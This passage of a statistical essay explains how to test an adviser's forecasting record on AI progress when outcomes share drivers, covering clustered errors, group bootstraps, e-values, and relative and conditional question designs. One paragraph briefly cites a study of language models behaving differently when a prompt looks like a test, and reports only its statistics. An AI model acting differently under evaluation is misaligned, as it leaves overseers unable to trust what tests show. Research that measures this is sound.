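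That balance came from errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published in various fields. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Benchmarks differed significantly from the other categories, with p-values below 0.01, but the test treated the questions as independent, so it may overstate the evidence.

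Prieto doubts that some of these questions measure AI progress. Many of the supercomputers behind the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. He found no obvious common cause for the biggest misses.

A smaller set of questions can give a rough range for the correlation. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a certain date. The community's probabilities implied about 17.5 yes answers, but only 11 events happened. If the questions were independent and the forecasts accurate, 11 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. Dillon warned that progress in AI probably links the outcomes, which would make such a low total less surprising. Of the 16 numerical questions Dillon also examined, eight resolved on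 the side of faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight on the other side.

A low count of yes answers is easier to explain if a slow period affected many questions at once, but an even split would be unusual in a period that was clearly fast or slow. The table gives the approximate chance of each of these two exact results under four correlations, assuming unbiased forecasts and a single driver that was equally likely to be fast or slow and affected every question alike.

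| Correlation between outcomes | Exactly 11 yes answers out of 41 | Exactly 8 of 16 on each side | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.0625 | 6% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 2% | 0.1% |

The best fit of these four values is 0.0625, the correlation assumed in the running example. It makes the two results about three times as likely as independence does, and about eight times as likely as a correlation of 0.25 does. Those ratios are too small to settle which value is right, and the data cannot firmly rule out 0.02 or 0.25. In the running example, telling skill from luck takes a record of about four and a half years if the correlation is 0.02 and more than 26 years if it is 0.25.

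The estimate could also be too high. If the community tends to overestimate the chance of yes, that bias could explain the shortfall of yes answers without any shared driver. Telling it from a slow period takes data from several periods, since either would leave a single total below the forecast. But Dillon's questions resolved at different times, so the correlation within one quarter could be higher than the average across the whole set.

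### Agreement between benchmark scores

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures the common factor more directly, using principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum gives positive weight to every benchmark and accounts for about half of the variation. By comparison, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* notes that a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores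 on cognitive tests.

Neither figure estimates the correlation between forecasting questions. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that cover several years of releases will rank models in a similar order, as Epoch AI notes about its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025. But a forecaster already knows that scores tend to rise, and a question tests only whether they rise faster or slower than expected.

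Suppose the general trend gives models' scores on two benchmarks a standard deviation of 20 points, and unrelated luck adds a standard deviation of 8 points on each. The correlation between the scores is then 400 ÷ (400 + 64), or 0.86, but someone who knew the trend would make unrelated errors on the two benchmarks. To measure the correlation between forecast errors, which is what matters here, a researcher would have to subtract a forecast from each score and correlate the differences over many periods.

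How closely benchmarks move together also depends on why they share a common factor. The post on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a company that improves it improves on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for all of that work. Faster progress would appear across benchmarks almost immediately in a deep world. Benchmarks could differ more from quarter to quarter in a contingent world, but a cut in investment would eventually slow them all.

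The analysis found some evidence for the contingent world. A weaker second pattern in the scores separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Claude models do better on agentic tasks, such as using a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a company's priorities can raise some scores without raising others.

A single release can also set many records at once, whatever the overall pace of AI progress. Google announced Gemini 3 with a table showing it in the lead on nineteen benchmarks. If there had been a question about the best score on each one, the release would have affected all nineteen questions on the same day.

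Even measures that look independent can share a flaw. Progress seemed to accelerate in 2024 on both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. *General capability* argues that a shared measurement problem might explain both, because the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what models can do at the time. An adviser who forecast faster progress on both measures might then be right twice for a reason that has little to do with AI's abilities.

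### Sorting questions by driver

The evidence suggests that several shared drivers, rather than one, affect AI progress questions. Metaculus's list of AI subjects includes capabilities, funding, legislation, company strategy, the popularity of research fields, adoption, export bans and hardware. The table sorts typical questions by the cause that probably matters most within a quarter. These assignments are judgements that no study has tested.

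| Likely driver | Typical questions | Evidence from past forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the best models | Epoch Capabilities Index, METR time horizons, benchmark records | Forecasters underestimated it in both the 2022 tournament and the Metaculus tournament |
| Choices of individual companies | Scores on one particular benchmark, OpenAI's risk levels | Cybench and SWE-bench Verified missed in opposite directions in 2025 |
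| Customer demand | Revenue, share of firms using AI | Revenue was almost double the median forecast for 2025 |
| Supply of chips and power | Price of computing, size of data centers | Forecasters overestimated computing measures in the Metaculus tournament |
| Investors' confidence | Valuations, capital expenditure | OpenAI's valuation fell behind *AI 2027* while its revenue ran ahead |
| Law and politics | New AI laws, export controls | None of the scored records above covers it separately |
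| Public attention | Opinion polls | Forecasters expected more than three times the actual level of concern in 2025 |

The largest group of questions that people like to ask about AI probably depends on the general ability of models. Manifold's questions on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's three-hour threshold both belong to this group, so an adviser who expected faster progress than the market would probably give both a higher probability than the market price. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later.

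That view did not help equally on every question. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff did especially well, relative to other forecasters, on Cybench and on public concern about AI. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than happened. So some luck cancels out across questions even for people with a consistent view, as a moderate correlation would predict.

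Hardware questions can move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Dillon describes one Metaculus question whose result fell far outside the forecast because demand from bitcoin miners had pushed up the price of graphics chips. Questions about data centers and spending are more closely tied to AI, but this investment takes time to affect benchmark scores. A company that spends more on chips this quarter may not train a better model with them until much later.

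Forecasters also disagree about what drives investment. Some members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel attributed high valuations and rapid data center construction to a bubble, while others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenue without adding staff. If the first group is right, investment could fall while benchmark scores keep rising. The second explanation would tie spending more closely to what models can do, so questions about the two would overlap more than the table suggests.

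A question's subject can therefore be a poor guide to what determines its answer. In 2025, OpenAI raised three risk levels, covering the seemingly separate areas of cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It assessed its own models in all three areas under one framework, and an adviser who expected it to be reluctant to raise any level would have been wrong three times for the same reason.

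## How can a record be tested when its questions are dependent?

Most comparisons of forecasters rely on a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of luck by resampling the questions. Karger and colleagues take the difference between two forecasters' scores on each ForecastBench question. They draw the same number of differences at random, with replacement, average them, and repeat this many times. The spread of these averages shows how much luck could have changed the result, provided that luck on one question is independent of luck on the others.

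They rely on varied subjects to keep dependence small, which is not possible when an adviser is tested only on AI. Variety also does not help when one question is scored several times. Their comparison with human forecasters has 498 scores from 200 questions, because most questions about data series are scored four times, at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days.

Changing the mix of questions does not test for dependence either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, also resamples individual scores. It finds that the top five models keep their order when the mix of event categories changes. Their ranking therefore doesn't depend on the mix, but a single cause could still have decided many questions within a category.

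### A record of 40 questions

Suppose an adviser answers eight AI progress questions in each of five quarters. As in the running example, the edge is 0.05 when the event happens and −0.15 when it does not.

| Quarter | Events that happened | Average edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 8 of 8 | 0.050 |

The average edge over the 40 questions is 0.025. If the questions are independent, its standard error is 0.0106, so the average is 2.4 standard errors above zero and a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 1.2%. That p-value is a little too low because the adviser's losses are rare and large. If the true chance were 0.75, the adviser would have no edge, and by an exact calculation 35 or more of the 40 events would happen about 4% of the time. The adviser passes at the 5% level by both calculations.

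But four of the five failures came in the third quarter. If the failures had fallen at random among the 40 questions, the chance of at least four landing in the same quarter would have been only about 2%. A slow quarter is a more likely explanation.

### Forming groups and estimating the correlation

The analyst first has to group questions that share a driver and a period, and should do so before any of them resolve. An analyst who already knows the outcomes could try several groupings and keep the one that gives the most convenient answer.

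Software can look for groups of related questions when nobody has labelled them. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) converts each benchmark question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses the Hopkins statistic to measure whether the questions cluster. The statistic is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters, and every benchmark in the study scored above 0.6. Similar wording is a weaker guide to dependence between forecasting questions. A question about a mathematics benchmark and one about a software benchmark may look unrelated, but the announcement of o3 affected both on the same day.

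The correlation between edges, ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from differences between groups. In the toy record, the five quarterly averages have a variance of 0.00188. Part of that is luck on individual questions. Within a quarter, the edges have an average variance of 0.00329, so averages of eight would vary by 0.00329 ÷ 8 = 0.00041 even without a driver. The remaining 0.00146 is the driver's part, which gives

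ρ = 0.00146 ÷ (0.00146 + 0.00329) ≈ 0.31

With eight questions a quarter, the design effect is about 3.2, so the 40 questions are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The analyst should do this calculation with edges rather than outcomes, because the correlation between edges also depends on the direction of the adviser's disagreements with the market.

Five quarters are too few to estimate ρ precisely. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which assumes normally distributed edges, gives a range from about 0.05 to 0.8. If ρ were really 0.0625, more than a third of records this size would give a negative estimate. An analyst who concluded from such an estimate that the questions were independent would repeat the original mistake. Scoring more forecasters on the same questions would not help much, because their scores would all cover the same five quarters.

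### Clustered standard errors

An analyst can skip the estimate of ρ and correct the standard error directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for tests of language models whose questions come in related groups. Let each question's deviation be its edge minus the average edge. The formula for comparing two forecasters is then

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²)

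Unrelated deviations within a group mostly cancel, which leaves the result close to the ordinary standard error, but deviations that move together produce large group totals and a larger standard error. In the toy record, the deviations total 0.2 in quarters 1, 4 and 5, zero in quarter 2 and −0.6 in quarter 3. The squares of these totals add up to 0.48, so the standard error is √0.48 ÷ 40 = 0.0173. The average edge is now 1.4 standard errors above zero, and the p-value rises to about 7%.

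Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on real benchmarks and found that it varied. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Its questions therefore carry as much information as 9,622 ÷ 3.05², or roughly 1,030, independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

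*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment, is a more extreme case. In it, 5,180 of the multiple-choice questions were generated from 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 per rule. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.896 between answers to questions from the same rule. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones. A comparison of the two best models gave a p-value of 0.15 when every question counted separately and 0.51 when each rule counted once. A ranking based on resampled questions put Claude Opus 4.6 clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, but at the level of rules no pair among the four closest models differed significantly.

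The figure of 130 is probably too low. The rule-level confidence intervals in the same paper are 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones, which implies an effective number of about 5,180 ÷ 3.2², or 500. The benchmark would then have a tenth of the information that its question count suggests. The models' accuracy also varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.222, a variance of 0.049. Right-or-wrong answers at 75% accuracy have a variance of 0.19, so differences between rules can explain only about a quarter of it. A value near 0.9 would make more sense as the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions than as the correlation between two of them.

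### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap can also resample whole groups of questions. The analyst draws five quarters with replacement and keeps all eight questions from each one. Some of the new records contain the bad quarter twice and others omit it, so the averages vary much more than when the analyst draws 40 single questions. For the toy record, about 2% of the resampled averages are zero or below with single questions, compared with 9% with whole quarters.

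*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds another stage. It draws 53 groups of results with replacement, then cases with replacement within each chosen group, and repeats this 2,000 times. The extra stage counts the luck on individual questions a second time, which widens the interval somewhat. For the toy record, it would raise the standard error from 0.0173 to about 0.019.

### When there are only a few groups

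Clustered standard errors and the group bootstrap both use the observed groups to estimate how much groups vary, and that estimate is poor when there are few groups. Suppose an adviser has no edge, the quarterly averages follow a normal distribution, and the analyst uses Miller's formula with the usual pass mark of 1.645 standard errors. The adviser should pass 5% of the time, but the actual rate is about 11% with five quarters, 8% with ten and 6% with 25.

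A simple correction multiplies the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, and takes the pass mark from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. When the groups are equal in size, this is the same as an ordinary t-test on the group averages. With five groups, the pass mark rises to 2.13. The toy record's standard error becomes 0.0194, its average edge is 1.3 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is 13%.

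Another option is an exact test, which does not need a normal distribution. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a sign-flip test that goes through every possible pattern of signs when there are no more than 12 results. Applied to quarterly averages, the test assumes that an adviser with no edge would have been as likely to get −0.05 in a quarter as +0.05. Five quarters have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Six of them give an average at least as high as the real one, so the p-value is 6/32, or 19%. The assumption of symmetry is doubtful here, because the adviser's losses are larger than the gains. With four quarters, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, so no record that short can pass at the 5% level, even if the adviser won every quarter.

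| Method for the toy record | What it treats as independent | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on 40 edges | Questions | 1.2% |
| Bootstrap of questions | Questions | 2% |
| Clustered standard error, usual pass mark | Quarters | 7% |
| Bootstrap of whole quarters | Quarters | 9% |
| t-test on five quarterly averages | Quarters | 13% |
| Sign-flip test on quarterly averages | Quarters | 19% |

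The wild cluster bootstrap is a common remedy when there are few groups. It keeps every group in the record and multiplies all the deviations in a group by the same random number, often +1 or −1. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies it to leaderboards of AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from only 12 software repositories, and a benchmark with three categories. The paper calls these comparisons stress tests because its theory assumes independent tasks and so does not show that the method is accurate in these cases. On SWE-bench Verified, the model listed third came first in 33.8% of the resamples, and the model listed first did in 30.6%.

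Even with 20 groups, different tests can give conflicting answers. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 responses each. For harmful responses, a standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but harmful responses were so rare in some of them that the standard errors became unstable. The paper uses 0.025 as its main result, but the effect is not significant under the bootstrap.

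The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose half of each quarter's questions in the toy record concern the general ability of models and half concern investment, and the four failures in the third quarter are split evenly between them. An analyst who believes the two drivers are unrelated can count ten groups instead of five. The t-test then gives a p-value of just under 5%, and the adviser passes. But if a slowdown in AI progress caused the failures in both groups, the analyst has counted one slowdown twice. Larger groups are safer when the link between drivers is uncertain, though they leave fewer groups to test.

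### Dependence between quarters

All of these tests assume that the groups are independent of one another. Economists who compare forecasts over time often use a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, which allows for links between neighbouring results. It starts from the series of score differences, such as the quarterly average edges, and replaces their variance with

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

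where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γ₁ is the covariance between quarters that are next to each other, γ₂ between quarters two apart, and so on. The standard error over T quarters is √(V/T). Positive covariances make the standard error larger.

Overlapping forecasts create such links even for a good forecaster. An adviser who forecasts one year ahead every quarter always has four sets of forecasts open, so a surprise can affect the edges in quarters up to three apart. The formula should therefore include enough covariances to cover at least the length of the overlap.

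The toy record has too few quarters for this correction to be reliable. Its neighbouring quarterly averages have an estimated correlation of about −0.17, because the bad quarter sits between better ones. Including that single covariance lowers the standard error from 0.0173 to 0.0141 and the p-value from 7% to 4%, so the adviser passes again. But five independent quarters would give an estimated correlation of about −0.2 on average, even though the true correlation is zero. The correction therefore treats a bias in short series as evidence that bad quarters make up for good ones.

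The test also assumes that conditions stay stable over time, as Choe and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. A later test by Giacomini and White allows conditions to change and compares forecasters' accuracy given the information available at the time. But it requires forecasters to use a fixed window of past data, and it is valid only if the dependence between periods fades as they get further apart. An adviser who keeps learning from the whole record of AI progress does not use a fixed window.

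### Forecasts made one after another

Dependence causes much less trouble if the adviser makes each forecast after the previous question has resolved. The probability of a series of events is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, however closely the events are linked. An adviser who takes earlier results into account is forecasting these conditional chances, such as the 0.75 in the running example after a quarter's first event fails to happen.

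Multiplying the forecasts together therefore gives the adviser's probability for the whole record, and the same is true of the market's prices. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is

log likelihood ratio = sum of ln(adviser's probability for what happened ÷ market's probability for what happened)

which is the sum of the differences in log score. If every market price is the true chance given what has already happened, the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, so a pass mark of 20 gives a test at the 5% level.

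When the market says 0.70 and the adviser says 0.80, the sum rises by 0.134 if the event happens and falls by 0.405 if it does not. If the true chance stays at 0.80, the sum rises by 0.026 per question on average, so it takes about 120 questions on average to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Lee shows that, for independent judgments, the total divergence determines whether any test can detect a difference.

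The figure of 120 is much lower than 396 because the two tests measure different things. The likelihood ratio tests whether the market price is exactly right, while the earlier test checks whether the adviser is better than the market. If the true chance is 0.75, the market is wrong but the adviser still has no edge. The sum then drifts down by only 0.001 per question, so it can easily reach the pass mark by luck. Over 396 questions, the adviser has nearly a 50% chance of reaching it at some point. A high ratio is evidence that the price was wrong, but it does not prove that following the adviser would have been better.

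The method also requires information to arrive in the right order, which is hard to guarantee when backtesting a language model. The model should know how earlier questions resolved and nothing about later ones. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines with date limits let later information through. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. They also warn that questions in training data can give away the answers to questions about earlier events. For example, if a model sees a question about who won an election before one about who won the primaries, the first can reveal the answer to the second.

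### Questions open at the same time

AI progress questions usually overlap. If an adviser answers 40 questions on the first day of a quarter, no forecast can take the outcomes of the other 39 into account. Multiplying the 40 ratios then treats the questions as independent.

Suppose the market's 0.70 is right on average, but the true chance is 0.80 in a fast quarter and 0.60 in a slow one. After one quarter of 40 questions, the ratio's expected value is about 3.3 instead of 1. The ratio has a 3.8% chance of passing 20 within that quarter, compared with 0.3% if the questions were independent. Each further quarter multiplies the expected value by another 3.3, so the 5% guarantee soon fails.

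The remedy is to ask the forecaster for joint probabilities, meaning the probability of each combination of outcomes. With two questions, the forecaster gives four numbers that add up to 1. For both the adviser and the market, the table uses the running example's covariance of 0.01 between outcomes.

| Outcome | Adviser | Market | Log ratio from joint forecasts | Sum of the separate log ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
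| Both events happen | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Only the first happens | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| Only the second happens | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| Neither happens | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.81 |

When both events go the same way, the joint forecasts give slightly less evidence than the two separate forecasts would suggest. The difference is small for one pair but large for 40 linked questions.

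A forecaster would need to give about a trillion probabilities to cover every combination of outcomes on 40 yes-or-no questions. They could instead give the chance that AI progress is fast that quarter, and the chance of each event if progress is fast and if it is slow. This takes 81 numbers and works if the questions are independent once the pace is known. The baseline is a bigger obstacle, since markets usually price each question separately. The tester has to assume how the market's probabilities for different questions are related, and the test result will depend partly on that assumption.

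ForecastBench already asks language models for joint forecasts. Half of the 1,000 questions in each set for models are pairs, and the model has to forecast all four combinations of outcomes. Karger and colleagues contrast a pair that is probably unrelated, such as a stock market record and Spain winning the World Cup, with a strongly linked pair, such as a stock market record and a recession.

The models did badly on these pairs. On a set that included them, the best model had an average Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.076 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had never seen the pairs, so the researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent, which should have put the superforecasters at a disadvantage. A model could therefore fail a joint test because it combines probabilities badly, even if its separate forecasts are good.

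### Checking the record as it grows

People who rely on an adviser will want to check the record every quarter instead of waiting for a date fixed in advance, but ordinary tests do not account for repeated checks. If an analyst runs a two-sided 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate is about 14%.

Some statistical tests stay valid however often someone checks the results. They use e-values, which have an expected value of at most 1 if the adviser has no edge. A large e-value is therefore evidence of skill. According to *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), 1 divided by an e-value is a conservative p-value, and an analyst may stop collecting data at any time without invalidating the test. The likelihood ratio above is an e-value for the claim that the market is right.

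A simple e-value for quarterly edges starts at 1, and after each quarter the analyst multiplies it by 1 + 6 × the quarter's average edge. Because each quarter enters as a single average, dependence among its questions does not invalidate the test. For the toy record, the factors are 1.30, 1.15, 0.70, 1.30 and 1.30, which give an e-value of 1.77, far below the pass mark of 20. The corresponding p-value is at most 57%. The 6 is close to the largest safe value, because with anything above 6.7, a quarter in which none of the events happened would make the e-value negative.

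This protection requires a longer record. In the running example, with 40 questions a quarter and a correlation of 0.0625, the e-value would take about 60 quarters on average to reach 20, while an ordinary test at a fixed date needs 34 quarters for 80% power.

These tests use different definitions of "no edge." The test in Henzi and Ziegel (2021), *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, and the bettor's e-value both start from the claim that the adviser is never better than the baseline. Rejecting that claim shows only that the adviser was better at some time. An adviser who beats the market after fast quarters and loses to it by the same amount after slow ones could pass, despite having no edge overall.

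Choe and Ramdas test whether one forecaster is better on average up to the present, which is closer to what someone choosing an adviser wants to know. They also calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability of containing the true average difference at every point in the record. Their method needs scores with known limits, such as the Brier score, but doesn't assume that conditions stay the same.

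They applied it to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the interval for the difference in Brier score showed that the odds were more accurate. Baseball provides thousands of games a year, and most have little bearing on one another. If one driver affects all of a quarter's questions in an AI record, the unit comparable to a game is the quarter, and ten years would supply only 40.

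## Which questions add the most independent evidence?

When one cause affects most of a quarter's questions, a tester gains more by asking a different kind of question than by asking more of the same kind. The table uses the running example to show how many quarters the adviser needs for 80% power under several designs.

| Questions in each quarter | Quarters needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 yes-or-no questions on one driver | 34 | Time |
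| 1,000 yes-or-no questions on one driver | 25 | 25 times as many questions a quarter |
| 10 questions on each of four unrelated drivers | 15 | Little evidence about any single driver |
| 40 relative questions, with no benchmark used twice | 10 | Needs 80 benchmarks, and gives no credit for foreseeing the pace |
| 40 questions conditional on the pace | 9 | Someone has to measure the pace |
| 40 forecasts of a full range of values | 36 | More work for the forecaster, with no gain at this number |

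Spreading the same number of questions over more quarters always adds independent evidence. If the adviser answers 320 questions on one driver, those questions count as about 54 independent ones over four quarters, 93 over eight and 146 over 16. A tester who can write only a limited number of questions should therefore ask a few every quarter, but will then wait years for the result.

### Questions on separate drivers

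If a tester splits 40 questions evenly among four unrelated drivers, each question shares its driver with only nine others. The design effect falls from 3.44 to 1.56, which shortens the record needed from 34 quarters to 15.

The drivers of AI progress are probably related, however. An investment boom could raise valuations, spending and eventually benchmark scores. If the effects of any two drivers have a correlation of 0.5, the record must cover about 25 quarters, so much of the gain disappears.

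A record that mixes topics also measures average skill across them, so an adviser might pass because of good forecasts about revenue and regulation while knowing nothing special about what models will be able to do. A test using only the ten questions on model ability would take about 62 quarters.

### Relative questions

A relative question is about which of two things will move further or happen first, such as which of two benchmarks will gain more points in a quarter or which of two companies will reach a given score first. Faster progress across the field helps both sides, so the overall pace has little effect on the answer.

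Suppose the adviser correctly expects benchmark A to gain 7.7 points next quarter and benchmark B to gain 4.1. A fast quarter adds 1.1 points to both gains, and a slow quarter subtracts 1.1 from both. Each benchmark's gain also varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Question | Chance in a fast quarter | Chance in a slow quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Will A gain at least 5 points? | 0.90 | 0.70 |
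| Will A gain more points than B? | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The question about A alone has the same chances as those in the running example. When the question compares A with B, the expected gap is 3.6 points in either kind of quarter. The gap has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so A finishes ahead 80% of the time. A market price of 0.70 would imply an expected gap of about 2.2 points. The adviser's average edge is still 0.01, but the pace no longer affects it, so 40 unrelated questions of this kind count as 40 independent questions.

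Those 40 questions need 80 benchmarks, because each benchmark should appear only once. If A is the favourite in two questions, A's own luck affects both, and the correlation between them is about 0.29, almost five times what the pace produced.

Pairing therefore halves the number of questions that a set of benchmarks can support. At the running example's correlation of 0.0625, it shortens the record needed only when there are more than 17 benchmarks. With 20 benchmarks, the record must cover 40 quarters at ten pairs a quarter, or 43 quarters at 20 separate questions a quarter. At a correlation of 0.25, pairing shortens the record with as few as six benchmarks.

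Independent questions comparing companies run out sooner, because five leading companies make only two pairs with no company in common. Repeating the comparison on many benchmarks adds little independent evidence, since a single release such as Gemini 3 can take the lead on nineteen of them.

The pace also has to move both sides of a comparison equally. If a fast quarter adds 1.1 points to A but only half as much to B, the chance that A finishes ahead still changes by about four percentage points with the pace. If all 40 questions had this imbalance in the same direction, the record would have to cover 13 quarters instead of 10. A benchmark close to its maximum score can't rise much at any pace, so it is a poor match for a new one.

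The larger drawback of relative questions is that they cancel out the pace of progress, so they don't test the judgement that people may most need from an adviser on AI. An adviser who expects a fast quarter and one who expects a slow quarter would give A the same 0.80 chance of finishing ahead. A government deciding how soon it needs new rules cares about the pace itself, and a good record on relative questions shows only that the adviser knows where progress will come.

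### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, and the tester scores it only if that other event does happen. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call conditional questions perhaps the most promising extension of their work on writing questions automatically. One of their questions already has this form, asking whether at least three states would pay to keep national parks open if the US government shut down in late 2025.

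For AI progress, the condition could be that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a stated amount during the quarter. Suppose the adviser correctly gives an event a probability of 0.90 if the quarter is fast and 0.70 if it is slow, while a crowd gives it 0.80 and 0.60. At the end of the quarter, the tester scores only the forecasts for the pace that occurred. The adviser's expected edge is 0.01 either way, so the pace adds no luck and about nine quarters are enough.

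That calculation assumes the index identifies the pace perfectly. If it labels the quarter correctly only four times in five, 64% of the covariance between outcomes remains, and the record needs 25 quarters. The condition also has to be separate from the questions it applies to. A benchmark that makes up a large part of the index would be a bad subject for a question, because its score helps determine whether the condition holds.

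Conditional questions have an advantage over relative ones because they can also test the adviser's judgement of the pace of progress. The adviser forecasts whether the quarter will be fast, and the tester scores that forecast separately. This adds only one result per quarter, so evidence about pace still builds up slowly, but a reader can see which kind of knowledge the adviser has. The main obstacle is finding a baseline, because markets rarely price such questions and the tester may have to collect crowd forecasts for both fast and slow quarters.

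### Forecasts of a whole range

If a question asks whether an index will reach 160, an adviser gets the same score whether the index ends at 160 or 175. The tester can use more of the result by asking for a probability for every possible value. One way to score this distribution is to add up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, which gives the continuous ranked probability score.

In the benchmark example, a market price of 0.70 for A gaining at least five points implies an expected gain about one point too low. If the adviser and the market both gave full, roughly normal distributions and the tester compared them by log score, the tester would need about 245 independent questions to detect the adviser's edge, instead of 396.

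However, the pace of progress affects the whole result, so the correlation between edges rises from 0.0625 to about 0.13. With five questions a quarter, asking for distributions still shortens the record needed from 99 quarters to about 74. With 40 questions a quarter, distributions require 36 quarters, slightly more than yes-or-no questions. Distributions are therefore most useful when good questions are scarce.

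There is some evidence that quantile forecasts show people's skill more clearly than probability forecasts do. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people sets of six questions about quantities. The correlation between people's accuracy in one survey and in another was 0.26 when they gave probabilities and 0.58 when they gave quantiles, which are the values they thought a result would fall below with stated probabilities. By the usual formula for how a test's reliability increases with its length, it would take about 24 probability questions to match six quantile questions. In simulations for the preprint with the same title, it also took fewer quantile questions than probability questions to identify skill.

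Part of that gain may come from exposing very poor forecasters, since a quantile answer can miss by much more than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing a good adviser from a market price is harder than spotting a very poor forecaster.

### Writing questions automatically

Software can now write far more questions than people can. Bosse and colleagues, at FutureSearch, built a system of language-model agents that start from a text such as a news article, search the web and propose up to seven questions. Other agents make the wording precise and reject questions that look trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve. In six days in autumn 2025, the system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. Agents also resolved the remaining questions a few weeks after the last one closed.

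The questions were good. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and found that three had no valid answer, whereas Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Each check took 13 minutes on average, so resolving the whole set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

The expert also found that the agents had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two of the 100 questions. That error rate matters when the edge is small. If a random 2% of outcomes in the running example are recorded incorrectly, the adviser's average edge falls from 0.0100 to 0.0076, and the number of independent questions needed rises from 396 to about 715.

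The large number of questions did not make their outcomes independent. All of them resolved between 15 October and 31 December 2025, within a single quarter. The set included 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, many of which one ceasefire could affect, and no group of questions on AI. To measure variety, the researchers had a language model rate the similarity of pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs completely different. This shows that the questions rarely repeat one another, but their outcomes could still be correlated.

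The researchers noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. A forecaster who expected institutions to be slow would have gained on almost all of these questions at once, much as an adviser who expects fast AI progress can gain on many benchmarks.

If the system wrote 1,499 questions on the general ability of AI models in one quarter, and the correlation between them was 0.0625, they would count as only about 16 independent questions.

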